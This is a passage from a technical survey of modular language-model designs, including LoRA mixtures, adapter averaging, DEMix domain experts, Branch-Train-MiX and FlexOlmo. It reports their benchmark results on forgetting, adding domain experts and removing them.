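| HotpotQA | 11.2 | 13.4 | 10.7 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
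| RACE-high (reading comprehension) | 30.4 | 86.1 | 75.3 | 80.6 | 86.5 |

LoRAMoE with the balancing term matched full fine-tuning on reading comprehension and beat the base model on every factual test. But its training data included about 256,000 questions from the training sets of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The factual tests therefore measure a task the model was fine-tuned on, so higher scores do not show that it kept abilities that fine-tuning did not cover.

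The filtered tests are the better evidence about stored knowledge, and the balancing term lowered the score on both. The term may have helped the model memorise answers that recur in the training data. The filtered tests are small, though, and the differences are about eight of 254 questions on TriviaQA and five of 357 on Natural Questions. A single LoRA adapter also kept the filtered TriviaQA score at the base model's level, so freezing the weights and limiting the rank may have prevented much of the loss without any gate.

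### Fixed averages and conflicting signs

A developer can avoid the gate by averaging several adapters into one, as AdapterSoup does for unseen websites, but the model then applies the same mixture to every token.

Besides clustering, Chronopoulou and colleagues tried choosing AdapterSoup's adapters by how similar sentences from the new site were to those from each training site. For Reuters, clustering selected the Daily Mail and the Express, while sentence similarity selected the Christian Science Monitor, Wired and Entrepreneur. Sentence similarity gave an average perplexity of 23.4 over the unseen sites, 0.3 higher than clustering. Both methods did slightly better than the best single adapter for each site, picked with hindsight, which gave 23.6.

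An unseen website has no adapter of its own, so averaging cannot dilute a specialised one. Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Generalizability of Mixture of Domain-Specific Adapters*, tested how averaging affects accuracy on tasks that already have an adapter. They trained adapters for 13 classification datasets, including film reviews, financial news, medical abstracts and hate speech, and averaged them in every possible combination.

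Accuracy generally fell as Nguyen and Le averaged more adapters. With RoBERTa, averaging all 13 adapters gave accuracy 11.9 percentage points lower than using each task's own adapter. The loss ranged from 4.2 points on matching questions with answers to 21.7 points on classifying sentences from medical abstracts. Nguyen and Le advise averaging no more than three, which lowered accuracy by less than three points on several datasets and occasionally raised it.

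Nguyen and Le attribute much of the damage to weights with opposite signs. If one adapter learned a weight of +0.8 and another learned −0.6 in the same position, their average is +0.1, and both adapters lose most of what they learned there. They found that accuracy fell more when the adapters disagreed in sign in a larger share of positions. Adapters trained on similar text did not always have similar signs. The MNLI adapter, for example, disagreed with the others unusually often, even though MNLI's text resembles that of several other datasets. Nguyen and Le therefore argue that choosing adapters by text similarity, as AdapterSoup does, can work poorly. Choosing the adapters with the fewest sign conflicts gave accuracy close to that of the best combinations, though it did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

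Averaging also weakens adapters that do not conflict. In an average of 13 adapters, a weight that only one of them uses shrinks to a thirteenth of its size. A pruning experiment helps to separate this shrinking from the effect of conflicts. Nguyen and Le set the smallest 80% or 90% of the weights to zero in the layers with the most conflicts, then averaged the adapters. This removes many conflicts but does not prevent the shrinking. The pruned mixtures were more accurate than the best mixtures of complete adapters, so interference between weights must account for part of the lost accuracy.

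### Choosing one adapter at full strength

Gates can also weaken adapters. If an adapter has learned to add 2 to a number in the vector and the gate gives it a weight of 0.6, it adds only 1.2. LoRAMoE trains its experts and router together, so the experts can adjust to this, but adapters that different groups have trained separately cannot if they stay frozen.

Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, avoid the problem by using a router that picks exactly one adapter per token and applies it at full strength. This router is hard to train because a small change in its scores usually leaves the chosen adapter, and therefore the output, unchanged, in which case the gradient is zero. To get around this, the researchers use a straight-through estimator. The model computes its output with the single chosen adapter, but computes the router's gradient as if it had used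 the softmax weights.

They used reinforcement learning to train five LoRA adapters, one each for mathematics, school science, medicine, reading comprehension and grammar. They then froze the adapters and trained the router and a small extra adapter on at most 1,000 examples per task. The table shows average accuracy over the five tasks for Llama models of two sizes.

| Method | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
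|---|---|---|
| Each task with its own adapter | 72.69 | 79.72 |
| One fixed merged adapter (LoRAHub) | 67.75 | 75.76 |
| Soft gate (MoLE, better of two settings) | 68.66 | 78.50 |
| One adapter per token | 72.07 | 79.80 |
| One adapter per prompt | 72.79 | 79.87 |

Gating did better than a fixed merge at both sizes, and choosing one adapter did better than blending several. A much simpler method did best by a small margin. It uses a small classifier to read the whole prompt and load one adapter, and the classifier identified the task correctly 99.7% of the time. Choosing an adapter for every token adds nothing when each prompt clearly belongs to one domain.

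Token-level routing helped when Molavi and colleagues put a mathematics problem and a reading question into the same prompt. It scored 73.0% on the reading questions, compared with 63.9% for the classifier, which could use only one adapter. On the mathematics it scored slightly lower, at 59.0% compared with 61.6%.

Their router always selects some adapter. Molavi and colleagues suggest adding an option to use no adapter, which would let the model use its original weights alone when none suits the input.

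### General skills inside the domain

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2024) argue in *More Than Catastrophic Forgetting* that a domain model must apply its general skills to domain problems as well as retain them. For example, to answer whether a private loan at 10% interest is legal, a model must apply the rule that Chinese law protects interest only up to four times a market rate. If that rate is 3.6%, it must also calculate that the limit is 14.4% and that 10% is below it. A model may be able to recite the law and do the arithmetic, yet fail to do both in one answer.

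To test this, the researchers trained a Chinese chat model with seven billion weights on questions about law articles that required no calculation, then tested it on legal questions that required calculation or logical reasoning. A second group of tests used prompts that requested help breaking the law or misstated it, so a good answer had to refuse or correct the user and cite the right article. In a third, the researchers trained the model to extract facts from legal documents, then tested it on summarising events and answering questions about them.

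A method called DAS limits changes to the parts of the network that matter most for general tasks. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it preserved the model's reasoning ability but did not help the model apply it to legal calculations. They scored the legal answers with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer. DAS raised the score on questions about law articles from 7.8 to 26.8, so the model had learned the training task. In the reasoning test, the model chose between two options exactly as accurately as the original. But on legal calculations it scored 5.9, compared with 6.9 for the original model and 19.7 for ordinary LoRA.

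DAS may also have taught the model only to answer questions that look like the training questions. The problem would then be narrow learning rather than a failure to combine two skills the model has. The tests do not distinguish between these explanations. BLEU is also a weak measure of arithmetic, since an answer can still score well if it quotes the right article and then miscalculates, as Liu and colleagues saw models do.

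They also tested a gate, based on the one in *Mixture-of-Domain-Adapters*, that gives a single LoRA adapter a weight between 0 and 1 for each token. When they trained on a mixture of legal and general data, the gated model averaged 19.9 on reasoning and calculation, compared with 16.3 for ordinary LoRA. The gate therefore seems to have helped, but in a separate analysis, contrary to the researchers' expectations, a similar gate gave the adapter high weights on the prompt and on the numbers of law articles, and relatively low weights on the content of the articles.

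Liu and colleagues' own adapter contains an attention layer, so its adjustment depends on earlier tokens as well as the current one. It averaged 20.7 on the same mixture, a modest gain over the gate. When trained on legal data alone, it did better than ordinary LoRA on reasoning but slightly worse on calculation (19.2 against 19.7).

### Routing back to the base model

Few studies of routed LoRA experts test general ability outside the training tasks. *Dynamic Mixture of Curriculum LoRA Experts for Continual Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2025) does so for a model that handles both images and text. After training on nine tasks in sequence, the model with routed experts kept more of its general ability than models trained with sequential fine-tuning or O-LoRA.

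Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *CPR for LLMs*, give the router the option of using the base model alone. At each step, the base model and a domain-trained version of it can each predict the next token, and the system combines their probabilities:

p = (1 − λ) p_base + λ p_domain

The router estimates how likely it is that the domain model is needed, and averages this estimate with those for earlier tokens to smooth out jumps. If the result is below 0.35, λ is 0 and only the base model is used to predict the token. If it is above 0.65, λ is 1 and only the domain model is used. In between, λ equals the estimate.

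The router's training labels come from running both models on the domain training text. A token is labelled as needing the domain model if the base model's top guess is wrong and the domain model's is right. If the base model is right, the token is labelled as not needing the domain model. Tokens that both models get wrong are left out of the router's training.

The domain model can be a fully fine-tuned copy or a LoRA adapter that the system switches on and off. Ki and colleagues tested both by training Gemma3-4B, an open Google model, on about 8,000 school mathematics problems. The general score is the average of the scores on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and a test of everyday knowledge.

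| Method | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.8 | 59.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, no router | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Soft gate over LoRA experts (MoLE) | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Router with fully fine-tuned copy | 56.1 | 61.4 |
| Router with LoRA adapter | 53.4 | 60.3 |

With the LoRA adapter, the system learned as much mathematics as full fine-tuning and scored slightly above the base model on the general tests. It needed 8.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16.6 for two complete models. The soft gate lost about three points on the general tests. LoRAMoE, which Ki and colleagues ran without its balancing term, lost 11.

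The router is trained only on domain text, so it must extrapolate on other text. When the domain model was the fully fine-tuned copy, the router used it for 34% of tokens on the mathematics tests and 22% on the general tests. Using it on the general tests did no visible harm, but this matters more when the domain model has lost much of its general ability. After full fine-tuning on financial questions, Gemma's MMLU score fell from 54.2% to 25.3%, about the same as random guessing. Routing raised it to 46.9%, still seven points below the base model.

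Routing can also reduce the new skill. In the same financial test, the domain model scored 55.8% on its own and 45.9% with the router. Ki and colleagues also paired Llama-3.1-8B with a public mathematics model built from it. The mathematics model averaged 85.4% on mathematics and 45.2% on the general tests. With the router, the pair scored 73.0% and 64.1%. It kept the base model's general ability but lost about a quarter of the improvement in mathematics.

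## DEMix: one feedforward expert per domain

The adapters and gates described so far are added to a finished model. DEMix, designed by Gururangan and colleagues, instead separates the domains during pretraining, so that a developer can later add an expert for a new domain or remove one for an unwanted domain. Later systems built from domain experts borrow heavily from this design.

### Training one expert per source

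The training corpus has 73.8 billion words from eight sources: newswire sentences, computer science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. Each document's domain label is its source, which takes no extra work to obtain and is a fair guide to the document's language.

DEMix replaces the feedforward layer in every block with eight experts, one per source. All the domains share the attention layers and the table that turns tokens into vectors. For a document with label d, the weight of expert j is

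gⱼ = 1 if j = d, and 0 otherwise

so every token of a court opinion passes through the legal expert in every block. The router has nothing to learn. In early tests, the researchers tried alternating expert layers with shared feedforward layers, but this did much worse on the most distinctive domains.

The DEMix models came in four sizes, all trained from scratch, with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights per GPU. These figures count the shared layers plus one domain's experts, which is all a GPU needs for its domain. The largest model has 7.0 billion weights in total, which implies about 0.8 billion for each domain and 0.5 billion shared. Each document uses only one domain's experts, so the computation per token is the same as in an ordinary model with 1.3 billion weights. Training at this size ran about 8% faster per GPU than for the ordinary model, because GPUs working on different domains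 have fewer updates to exchange.

### Mixing experts by Bayes' rule

New text often has no label, or resembles several domains at once. When using the model, Gururangan and colleagues therefore let all eight experts predict the next token and average their predictions:

p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = Σ gⱼ pⱼ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here pⱼ is the model's prediction with expert j in every block. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

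gⱼ = wⱼ Lⱼ / Σ wᵢ Lᵢ

The prior wⱼ is expert j's weight before the text begins, and Lⱼ is the probability it assigned to the text so far. An expert gains weight by predicting the text well, and this weighting requires no training.

Suppose two experts start with equal priors, and one has a loss 0.1 nats lower on each of the first 50 tokens. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and a loss 0.1 nats lower per token means a perplexity about 10% lower.) After ten tokens, the better expert's weight is about 0.73. After 50, it is 5 nats ahead, so it has assigned the text e⁵, or about 148, times as much probability as the other expert, and its weight is 148/149, or about 0.993. Because small advantages accumulate this way, the mixture usually puts most of its weight on one expert or a few when the text is long.

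The researchers tried three kinds of prior. A uniform prior gives each of the eight experts equal weight. An updating prior is a running average of the weights from earlier sequences, with recent ones counting more. A cached prior is calculated before the test by running the model on 100 sequences (102,400 tokens) from the same source, and then stays fixed. The cached prior worked best, but it requires a sizeable sample. In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) add that it assumes neighbouring documents are alike. That assumption is reasonable for a batch of contracts but not for a stream of unrelated questions.

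Mixing also takes more computation, because all eight experts have to run unless the developer drops those with negligible weight. The comparisons with ordinary models match computation during training but not at test time.

### Results on familiar and unseen domains

The researchers compared DEMix with dense models, in which every document trains the same weights. They also tested GShard, a mixture-of-experts model whose router learns which two experts to send each token to. The eight unseen domains include COVID-19 research, GitHub code, old books, tweets and commercial contracts. The table shows average perplexity for the smallest and largest models.

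| Model | Training domains, smallest | Training domains, largest | Unseen domains, smallest | Unseen domains, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20.6 | 13.8 | 25.9 | 17.8 |
| Dense, equal data from each domain | 19.9 | 13.6 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| The same, with a token naming the domain | 19.2 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 18.0 |
| DEMix, single expert | 18.4 | 13.8 | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| DEMix, mixed with cached prior | 17.8 | 13.4 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
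| GShard | 17.2 | 12.7 | 24.0 | 17.2 |

On the training domains, DEMix with mixing has 14% lower perplexity than the dense model at the smallest size, but only 3% lower at the largest. At the largest size, a much simpler method, starting each text with a token that names its source, reaches the same perplexity as DEMix (13.4) with less than a fifth of the weights.

These figures come from single training runs. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) retrained DEMix on the same data in *Branch-Train-Merge* and compared it with a dense model that saw equal amounts of each domain. DEMix's perplexity was about 8% lower at the three smaller sizes and 3.5% lower at the largest. They repeated the smallest model with eight random seeds and got mean perplexities of 18.2 for DEMix and 19.9 for the dense model, with standard deviations of 0.82 and 0.23. The advantage therefore looks real, but a difference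 of a few tenths between separately trained models means little.

On unseen domains, a single expert had higher perplexity than the dense model at every size, even when the researchers chose the best of the eight experts for each domain. Mixing the experts beat the dense model at the smallest size. At the largest, it only matched the dense model trained on equal data (17.0 against 17.1), and mixing with a uniform prior was clearly worse, at 18.7. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between domains. On tweets, DEMix did 67% better than the dense models on average across the four sizes, which could account for much of the overall gain.

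GShard predicted the training domains better than DEMix at three of the four sizes, but it had far more weights (52.5 billion in the largest model). DEMix predicted unseen domains better at every size. For a developer who wants removable parts, the more important difference is that GShard's router spread each domain over nearly all its experts, so it had no separate legal or medical expert to remove.

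### Where one label per document falls short

The averages for the largest model conceal losses on three domains. The table shows perplexity on each.

| Domain | Dense | DEMix, expert matching the label | DEMix, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire sentences | 11.8 | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| Computer science papers | 13.5 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| Court opinions | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Medical papers | 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
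| Web pages | 13.8 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| News articles | 12.5 | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| Reddit comments | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 14.0 | 12.6 | 12.5 |

Gururangan and colleagues attributed the losses to overlap between domains. A web page may contain news, a product review or medical advice, so a model of web pages gains from training on the other domains, which hard assignment prevents. The mixing weights support this explanation. After 100 sequences of Reddit text, the model gave about 80% of the weight to the Reddit expert, 11% to the web expert and 8% to the news expert. Experts also did better on another domain when it shared more word pairs with their own, although the correlation was modest, at 0.40. They concluded that a discrete notion of domain is "too rigid". Mixing the experts repaired the loss on Reddit but not on web pages or news.

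Part of the loss may instead come from how the training text was sampled. The dense model in this table appears to have been trained on each domain in proportion to its share of the corpus, which is about 34% Reddit and 20% news. For DEMix, each domain made up an eighth of the training text, so it was trained on much less Reddit and news. Web pages make up only 9% of the corpus, so the sampling difference can't directly explain the loss on them.

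Grouping documents by content can work slightly better than grouping them by source. In 2023, Gururangan and colleagues clustered documents by the words they contain and trained a separate model on each cluster. The clusters only partly matched the labels of academic papers. Environmental science mostly had a cluster to itself, while computer science and physics were spread over several. On a subset of the Pile, a mixed public corpus, experts trained on clusters predicted held-out text slightly better than experts trained on source labels. The grouping does have to reflect content, since experts trained on random groups of web documents did worse than a single dense model.

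Wang and colleagues object that domain labels are ambiguous, hard to obtain for a whole pretraining corpus and difficult to extend to new domains. But their model, which uses no labels, scored slightly below an ordinary mixture of experts on four of five groups of tests. Keeping a document within a limited set of experts may therefore reduce performance even without fixed domains.

Hard assignment also fails when one document contains several kinds of text, and Bayesian mixing adjusts slowly when the text changes from one kind to another. Suppose an article opens with 200 tokens of prose, on which the prose expert is better by 0.47 nats per token, giving it a lead of 94 nats. If the article then turns to formulas and the mathematics expert is better by the same margin, that expert needs another 200 tokens to catch up.

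*Evidence-Aligned Local Composition of Discrete Experts for Sequence Restoration* (2026) reports margins of about this size when combining an expert for prose with one for mathematical notation. The task was to fill in hidden tokens in scientific articles. Weighting the experts by evidence from the nearby text gave 69.1% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for a fixed weighting and 67.3% for equal weights. A DEMix router reached 65.3%, which was worse than using the better expert alone. DEMix was originally used to predict the next token, which is a different task from filling gaps, so the exact figures may not carry over.

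### Adding experts for new domains

To add a domain, Gururangan and colleagues first run a sample of its text through the model and see which expert receives the most weight. They copy that expert in every block, then train only the copies on the new text. They started from the medical expert for COVID-19 papers and from the web expert for old books. Training each new expert took at most one hour on eight GPUs and updated about 10% of the model's parameters.

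For comparison, continuing to train all the weights of the dense models on each new domain raised perplexity on the old domains by an average of 70% at the smallest size and by 17 to 21% at the other three.

With DEMix, the researchers added experts for all eight new domains to the same model, giving it 16.

| Model | New domains, 8 experts | New domains, 16 experts | Old domains, 8 experts | Old domains, 16 experts |
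|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 21.4 | 16.0 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| Largest | 17.0 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

DEMix's perplexity fell by about a quarter on the new domains and did not rise on the old ones. Fully retraining the dense models lowered perplexity on the new domain more, by an average of 55% at the smallest size and 44% at the largest. These percentages are not directly comparable with DEMix's, because the dense models started from higher perplexities and the averages may be calculated differently. DEMix did better than full retraining on COVID-19 papers and on papers about language processing, where it already had a closely related expert to copy.

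The experiment doesn't show how much the dense models would have forgotten if their retraining had stopped once they had learned as much as DEMix. The researchers also didn't try mixing some old text into the retraining data. The 70% figure therefore applies only to one way of retraining a small model.

### Is forgetting impossible?

In the 2021 version of the paper, Gururangan and colleagues wrote: "Because the original model is not changed, forgetting is impossible." The published 2022 version drops this sentence but still describes the method as adapting without forgetting.

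The sentence is correct about recoverability, since a developer who gives the new expert a prior of zero gets exactly the original predictions.

The model can still get worse on old text, because the new experts can contribute to predictions there. If the COVID-19 expert receives some of the weight on an ordinary medical paper, the predictions for that paper change and could get worse.

Bayes' rule limits how much adding experts can hurt. The probability the mixture gives a whole text is the average of the experts' probabilities, weighted by their priors. Suppose the model goes from eight experts with priors of 1/8 to sixteen with priors of 1/16. Each old expert now contributes half as much, and the new experts can only add to the total, so the text's probability falls by at most half. This raises the total loss by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Perplexity then rises by less than 0.1% over a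 sequence of 1,024 tokens, but could rise by as much as 7% over a ten-token question.

A badly chosen prior loosens the limit. If a cached prior gives the right expert a weight of only 0.001, the total loss can be up to 6.9 nats higher than with that expert alone. The weight could be this low when the text comes from a different source than the sample used to set the prior.

Consistent with the calculation, old-domain perplexity did not rise at any of the four sizes, and on medical papers it fell by an average of 2.4%. Both sets of figures come from the same frozen weights, so differences between training runs can't hide any damage. But the researchers set the priors using samples from each old domain and measured only perplexity. They did not test whether the enlarged model still answers questions as well, or how it handles short prompts from unknown sources.

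### Removing an expert

If a developer wants a model to stop using part of its training data, such as a collection that contains hate speech, DEMix lets them remove the expert for that data. Gururangan and colleagues tested this on the smallest model by removing each expert in turn and measuring perplexity on its domain. They then trained new models without that domain's data.

| Domain | All experts | Matching expert removed | Never trained on the domain |
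|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing a domain's expert raised the model's perplexity on that domain by 83% of the gap between the full model and one retrained without the domain. On web pages and news, the model with the expert removed did worse than the retrained one. The comparison is imperfect because the retrained models had an expert for old books in place of the missing one, and it may have helped them with general prose.

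Removing an expert doesn't erase everything the model learned from the unwanted text, because the shared layers also learned from it. In the smallest model, each document passes through about 125 million weights, of which roughly 70 million are shared and remain after an expert is removed. The researchers warn that removal doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten the content, and that it may still produce harmful text. Average perplexity can't show whether the content is forgotten, since a model may predict court opinions poorly overall and still reproduce a passage from one.

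In Branch-Train-Merge, Li and colleagues gave each domain a completely separate model, with no shared layers, and got lower perplexity than DEMix at every size. But all the experts were copied from one initial model, so they guarantee a domain's removal only if that model had not seen the domain. Removing an expert raised perplexity on its domain by an average of 9.4 when the initial model was trained on all eight domains, and by 11.9 when it was trained only on Wikipedia. Other experts may also have learned from similar text, so the effect of a removal depends on how much the domains overlap.

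The same difficulty arises when developers try to separate knowledge after pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes training a pretrained mixture so that hazardous knowledge goes into removable experts. The training rule keeps new hazardous text out of the original experts but does not remove hazardous knowledge they already contain, so the method includes a cleanup step after the removable experts are deleted.

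## Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo: experts trained apart and joined later

DEMix gives each domain its own feedforward layers, but they all have to be trained in one run because they share the attention layers. Training experts completely apart would let a hospital and a newspaper each train one on its own computers without pooling their text. But experts that have never trained together may not work together once joined.

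Branch-Train-Merge combines only the predictions of whole models. Branch-Train-MiX builds one network from the experts, then trains it further on data from every domain. FlexOlmo trains each expert beside a frozen public model so that the experts can be combined without pooling their data.

### Branch-Train-Merge: mixing the predictions of whole models

Li and colleagues first trained one model on the same eight domains as DEMix. Halfway through the training budget, they made eight copies and trained each on a single domain, without sharing updates between them. The system then mixes all eight models' predictions by Bayes' rule, as DEMix does.

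At the largest size, with 1.3 billion weights each, the models together reached a perplexity of 13.0 on the training domains and 16.3 on unseen ones, compared with 14.2 and 18.4 for a single dense model trained for the same number of updates. The advantage depends on dividing the data by domain. When the researchers gave each model a random eighth of the corpus, perplexity on the training domains was 17.4, worse than the dense model's 14.2.

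To avoid running eight models, Li and colleagues also tried averaging their weights into a single model. An equal average did badly, with a perplexity of 18.0, but an average weighted by each model's relevance to the text reached 13.4. Averaging works only if the models share a first phase of training. When the researchers skipped that phase in smaller models, the averaged model had perplexities in the thousands, even though all the copies started from the same random weights.

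Branch-Train-Merge started new experts from the same kind of weighted average and built up a set of 64 in four rounds. The set performed about as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with 2.5 times as much compute.

Mixing the experts' predictions does not produce a single network. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Branch-Train-MiX* that the combined system therefore cannot undergo supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

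### How Branch-Train-MiX builds one network

Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta made three copies of Llama-2-7B and continued pretraining one on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion tokens of code and one on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They then combined these three models and the original into a mixture of experts. In each block, the four models' feedforward layers become four experts, and a new router sends each token to two of them. They averaged all the other weights, including those in the attention layers, across the four models.

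Averaging the attention layers weakens what each specialist learned in them. If training on mathematics raised an attention weight from 0.50 to 0.58 and it stayed at 0.50 in the other three models, the merged weight is 0.52. Sukhbaatar and colleagues accept this because they assume that attention layers specialise less than feedforward layers.

At this point the router is untrained, and the averaged layers have never been trained with these experts. The researchers therefore train the whole model on another 80 billion tokens. About 81% of this text comes from the three domains and 19% from Llama-2's original pretraining mixture.

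### What the specialists forgot

Before joining the models, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested each one separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.7 | 12.8 | 16.4 | 58.5 | 46.1 |
| Mathematics specialist | 39.5 | 25.0 | 14.4 | 37.1 | 52.0 |
| Code specialist | 12.0 | 31.7 | 11.5 | 29.9 | 39.6 |
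| Wikipedia specialist | 11.7 | 11.0 | 21.8 | 57.2 | 43.1 |

The code specialist lost almost half of Llama-2's score on TriviaQA, and the mathematics specialist lost more than a third. The code specialist forgot this much even though about 7% of its training data was general natural language and another 10% was natural language about code. The mathematics specialist improved on MMLU, perhaps because many of that test's subjects involve mathematics, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed its forgetting.

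### What Branch-Train-MiX kept

The next table compares ways of combining the domains. The dense model is a single Llama-2-7B trained on the same data as Branch-Train-MiX, in the same order. Sparse upcycling makes four identical copies of Llama-2's feedforward layers and trains the resulting mixture on all the domains together. "Knowledge" is the average of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the last column averages all twelve individual tests.

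| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | MMLU | Mathematics | Code | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 37.4 | 63.3 | 46.1 | 8.6 | 16.8 | 40.7 |
| Dense, same data | 39.6 | 63.3 | 49.8 | 18.3 | 25.8 | 44.5 |
| Sparse upcycling, similar compute | 41.3 | 62.9 | 52.1 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, two models per prompt | 26.9 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 21.5 | 36.6 | 43.4 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 41.0 | 63.5 | 52.5 | 27.4 | 34.0 | 47.9 |

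Branch-Train-MiX recovered nearly everything the specialists had forgotten. It scored 57.1 on TriviaQA, just below Llama-2's 58.5. It also kept most of what the specialists had learned about mathematics and code.

Branch-Train-Merge included the unmodified Llama-2 among its four models but did not retain Llama-2's ability on TriviaQA, scoring only 38.5. In this comparison, it selected two models for each prompt by comparing the prompt's words with each model's training text, and evidently often selected poorly.

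Much of Branch-Train-MiX's retention of general ability probably comes from the mixed data in its last stage of training, because the dense model was trained on the same data and also kept its reasoning score and improved on knowledge. Branch-Train-MiX learned much more mathematics and code than the dense model, but it uses 11.1 billion weights per token instead of 6.7 billion.

Training the specialists apart mainly made training faster. Branch-Train-MiX processed 533 billion tokens in 926 GPU-days, while sparse upcycling processed 252 billion in 1,007. Sparse upcycling scored only 0.6 points lower on average.

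### What the experts do after joint training

The experts do not keep strictly to their own domains after joint training. Without a balancing penalty, the router relied heavily on the mathematics expert and sent almost nothing to the code expert. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss:

L_LB = α N Σ uᵢ pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, uᵢ is the average weight that expert i receives after the router discards the lower scores, and pᵢ is its average weight before that step. If the router uses four experts equally, each uᵢ and pᵢ is 1/4 and the penalty is α. If it always puts all the weight on one of them, the penalty is 4α.

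In short runs of 10 billion tokens, the penalty raised the HumanEval score from 19.5 to 27.4 but lowered the GSM8K score from 34.6 to 29.8. It also made the code expert the most used on both code and mathematics, so an expert's original domain is only a rough guide to its role in the joined model.

In another short run without the penalty, the researchers froze all four experts during joint training. The average over five tests was 34.7, compared with 34.6 when the experts were trained too. Joint training seems mainly to fit the router and the averaged layers to the experts, which already have enough domain knowledge.

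Branch-Train-MiX doesn't suit owners who can't share their text, because joint training needs data from every domain. Developers also can't fully remove a domain later. For example, deleting the code expert leaves some of the effects of the code data in the attention layers, which combine what every specialist learned. For the same reason, a developer can restore the original Llama-2 only from a saved copy.

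### FlexOlmo: training beside a frozen public expert

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for pooled data. The team, many of whom work at the Allen Institute for AI, designed the system for organisations such as hospitals and financial firms, which may be unable to share their text and may later have to withdraw it.

FlexOlmo starts with an ordinary model with seven billion weights, trained on one trillion tokens of public web text. Seven domain datasets stand in for private owners' data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. Each owner trains an expert on 50 billion tokens from its own dataset.

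To do this, the owner takes the public model and adds a second feedforward layer beside the existing one in every block. The two layers start out identical, and a router sets how much each one contributes. The owner then trains only the new layer and its part of the router. The attention layers and the original feedforward layer, which serves as the public expert, stay frozen.

The new expert therefore learns to work with the public expert. Suppose good predictions on mathematical text require a layer to output 10, but the public expert outputs 6. An expert trained alone would learn to output 10, and an equal mixture of the two would give 8. An expert trained beside the public one can learn to output 14, which makes the mixture 10. This doesn't guarantee that several new experts will work together. If a second new expert also outputs 14 and all three are weighted equally, the result is 11.3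 instead of 10. But all the experts start from the same layer and train with the same frozen attention, so they should stay more compatible than independently trained models.

Shi and colleagues tested paired training in a smaller version with the public expert and experts for mathematics, educational text and code. Without paired training, the average score across all tests fell from 46.7 to 38.8. About half of the drop came from mathematics, where the score fell from 51.5 to 19.3. A separate mathematics specialist scored 50.4, so the domain data could teach the skill, but the joined model failed to use that skill.

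### Assembling a router without pooled data

A router normally learns by comparing all the experts on the same text, which would require pooled data. FlexOlmo's router is a matrix with one row for each expert. For a token with vector x, expert i's score is the dot product rᵢ · x, where rᵢ is that expert's row. Each owner trains one row, and the developer stacks the rows. The developer can add or remove an expert by adding or removing its row.

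The rows start from document embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole documents. For each source, Shi and colleagues run a sample S of 1,000 documents through GritLM-7B, an existing embedding model, and average the results:

rᵢ = (1/|S|) Σ E(d), summed over the documents d in S

Here E(d) is the embedding of document d. The public expert's row stays frozen, and the owner trains the new row together with the new expert.

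This starting point gives each domain a distinct row. Rows trained from random starting values ended up very similar to one another, which made it harder to combine several experts. Starting from the public model's own internal vectors also worked less well, scoring 43.5 on average instead of 46.7.

### Why pairwise training needs a negative bias

Each new row is trained only against the public row, and only on text from its own domain. The mathematics row is trained to score higher than the public row on mathematics, but it is not trained to score low on news. Suppose a token in a news article scores 2.0 on the public row, 2.6 on the news row and 2.8 on the mathematics row. The joined model would then rank the mathematics expert above the news expert, although neither owner's training compared the mathematics and news rows.

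Shi and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a negative bias bᵢ to each new expert's score. The new expert beats the public expert only when

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

If the bias is −1, a row must score more than 1 above the public row to outrank it. This stricter condition pushes the row to match its own domain more closely, and doubtful tokens go to the public expert. In the example, the news and mathematics scores become 1.6 and 1.8, so the public expert now ranks first.

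An equal bias doesn't change the order of the new experts, so mathematics still ranks above news. It can help them compete with each other only indirectly, by making each row more specific during training. Removing the bias lowered the average slightly, from 46.7 to 45.8, in a test with only 100 questions per subtask.

### Tuning the router on public look-alikes

Owners can help improve the router further without sharing their private text. Each owner trains a small classifier to distinguish its own documents from public ones, then uses it to find the public documents that most resemble its own. The developer collects these public documents from all the owners and tunes the router's rows on them, together with ordinary public text. The tuning uses five billion tokens in total and leaves the experts unchanged.

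The full model, with all seven domain experts, needed router tuning to keep its general ability. On five tests of short written answers to questions, the public model scored 58.8, while the full model scored 53.2 without router tuning and 59.8 with it. The smaller model scored 58.6 without tuning, so it had lost almost no general ability.

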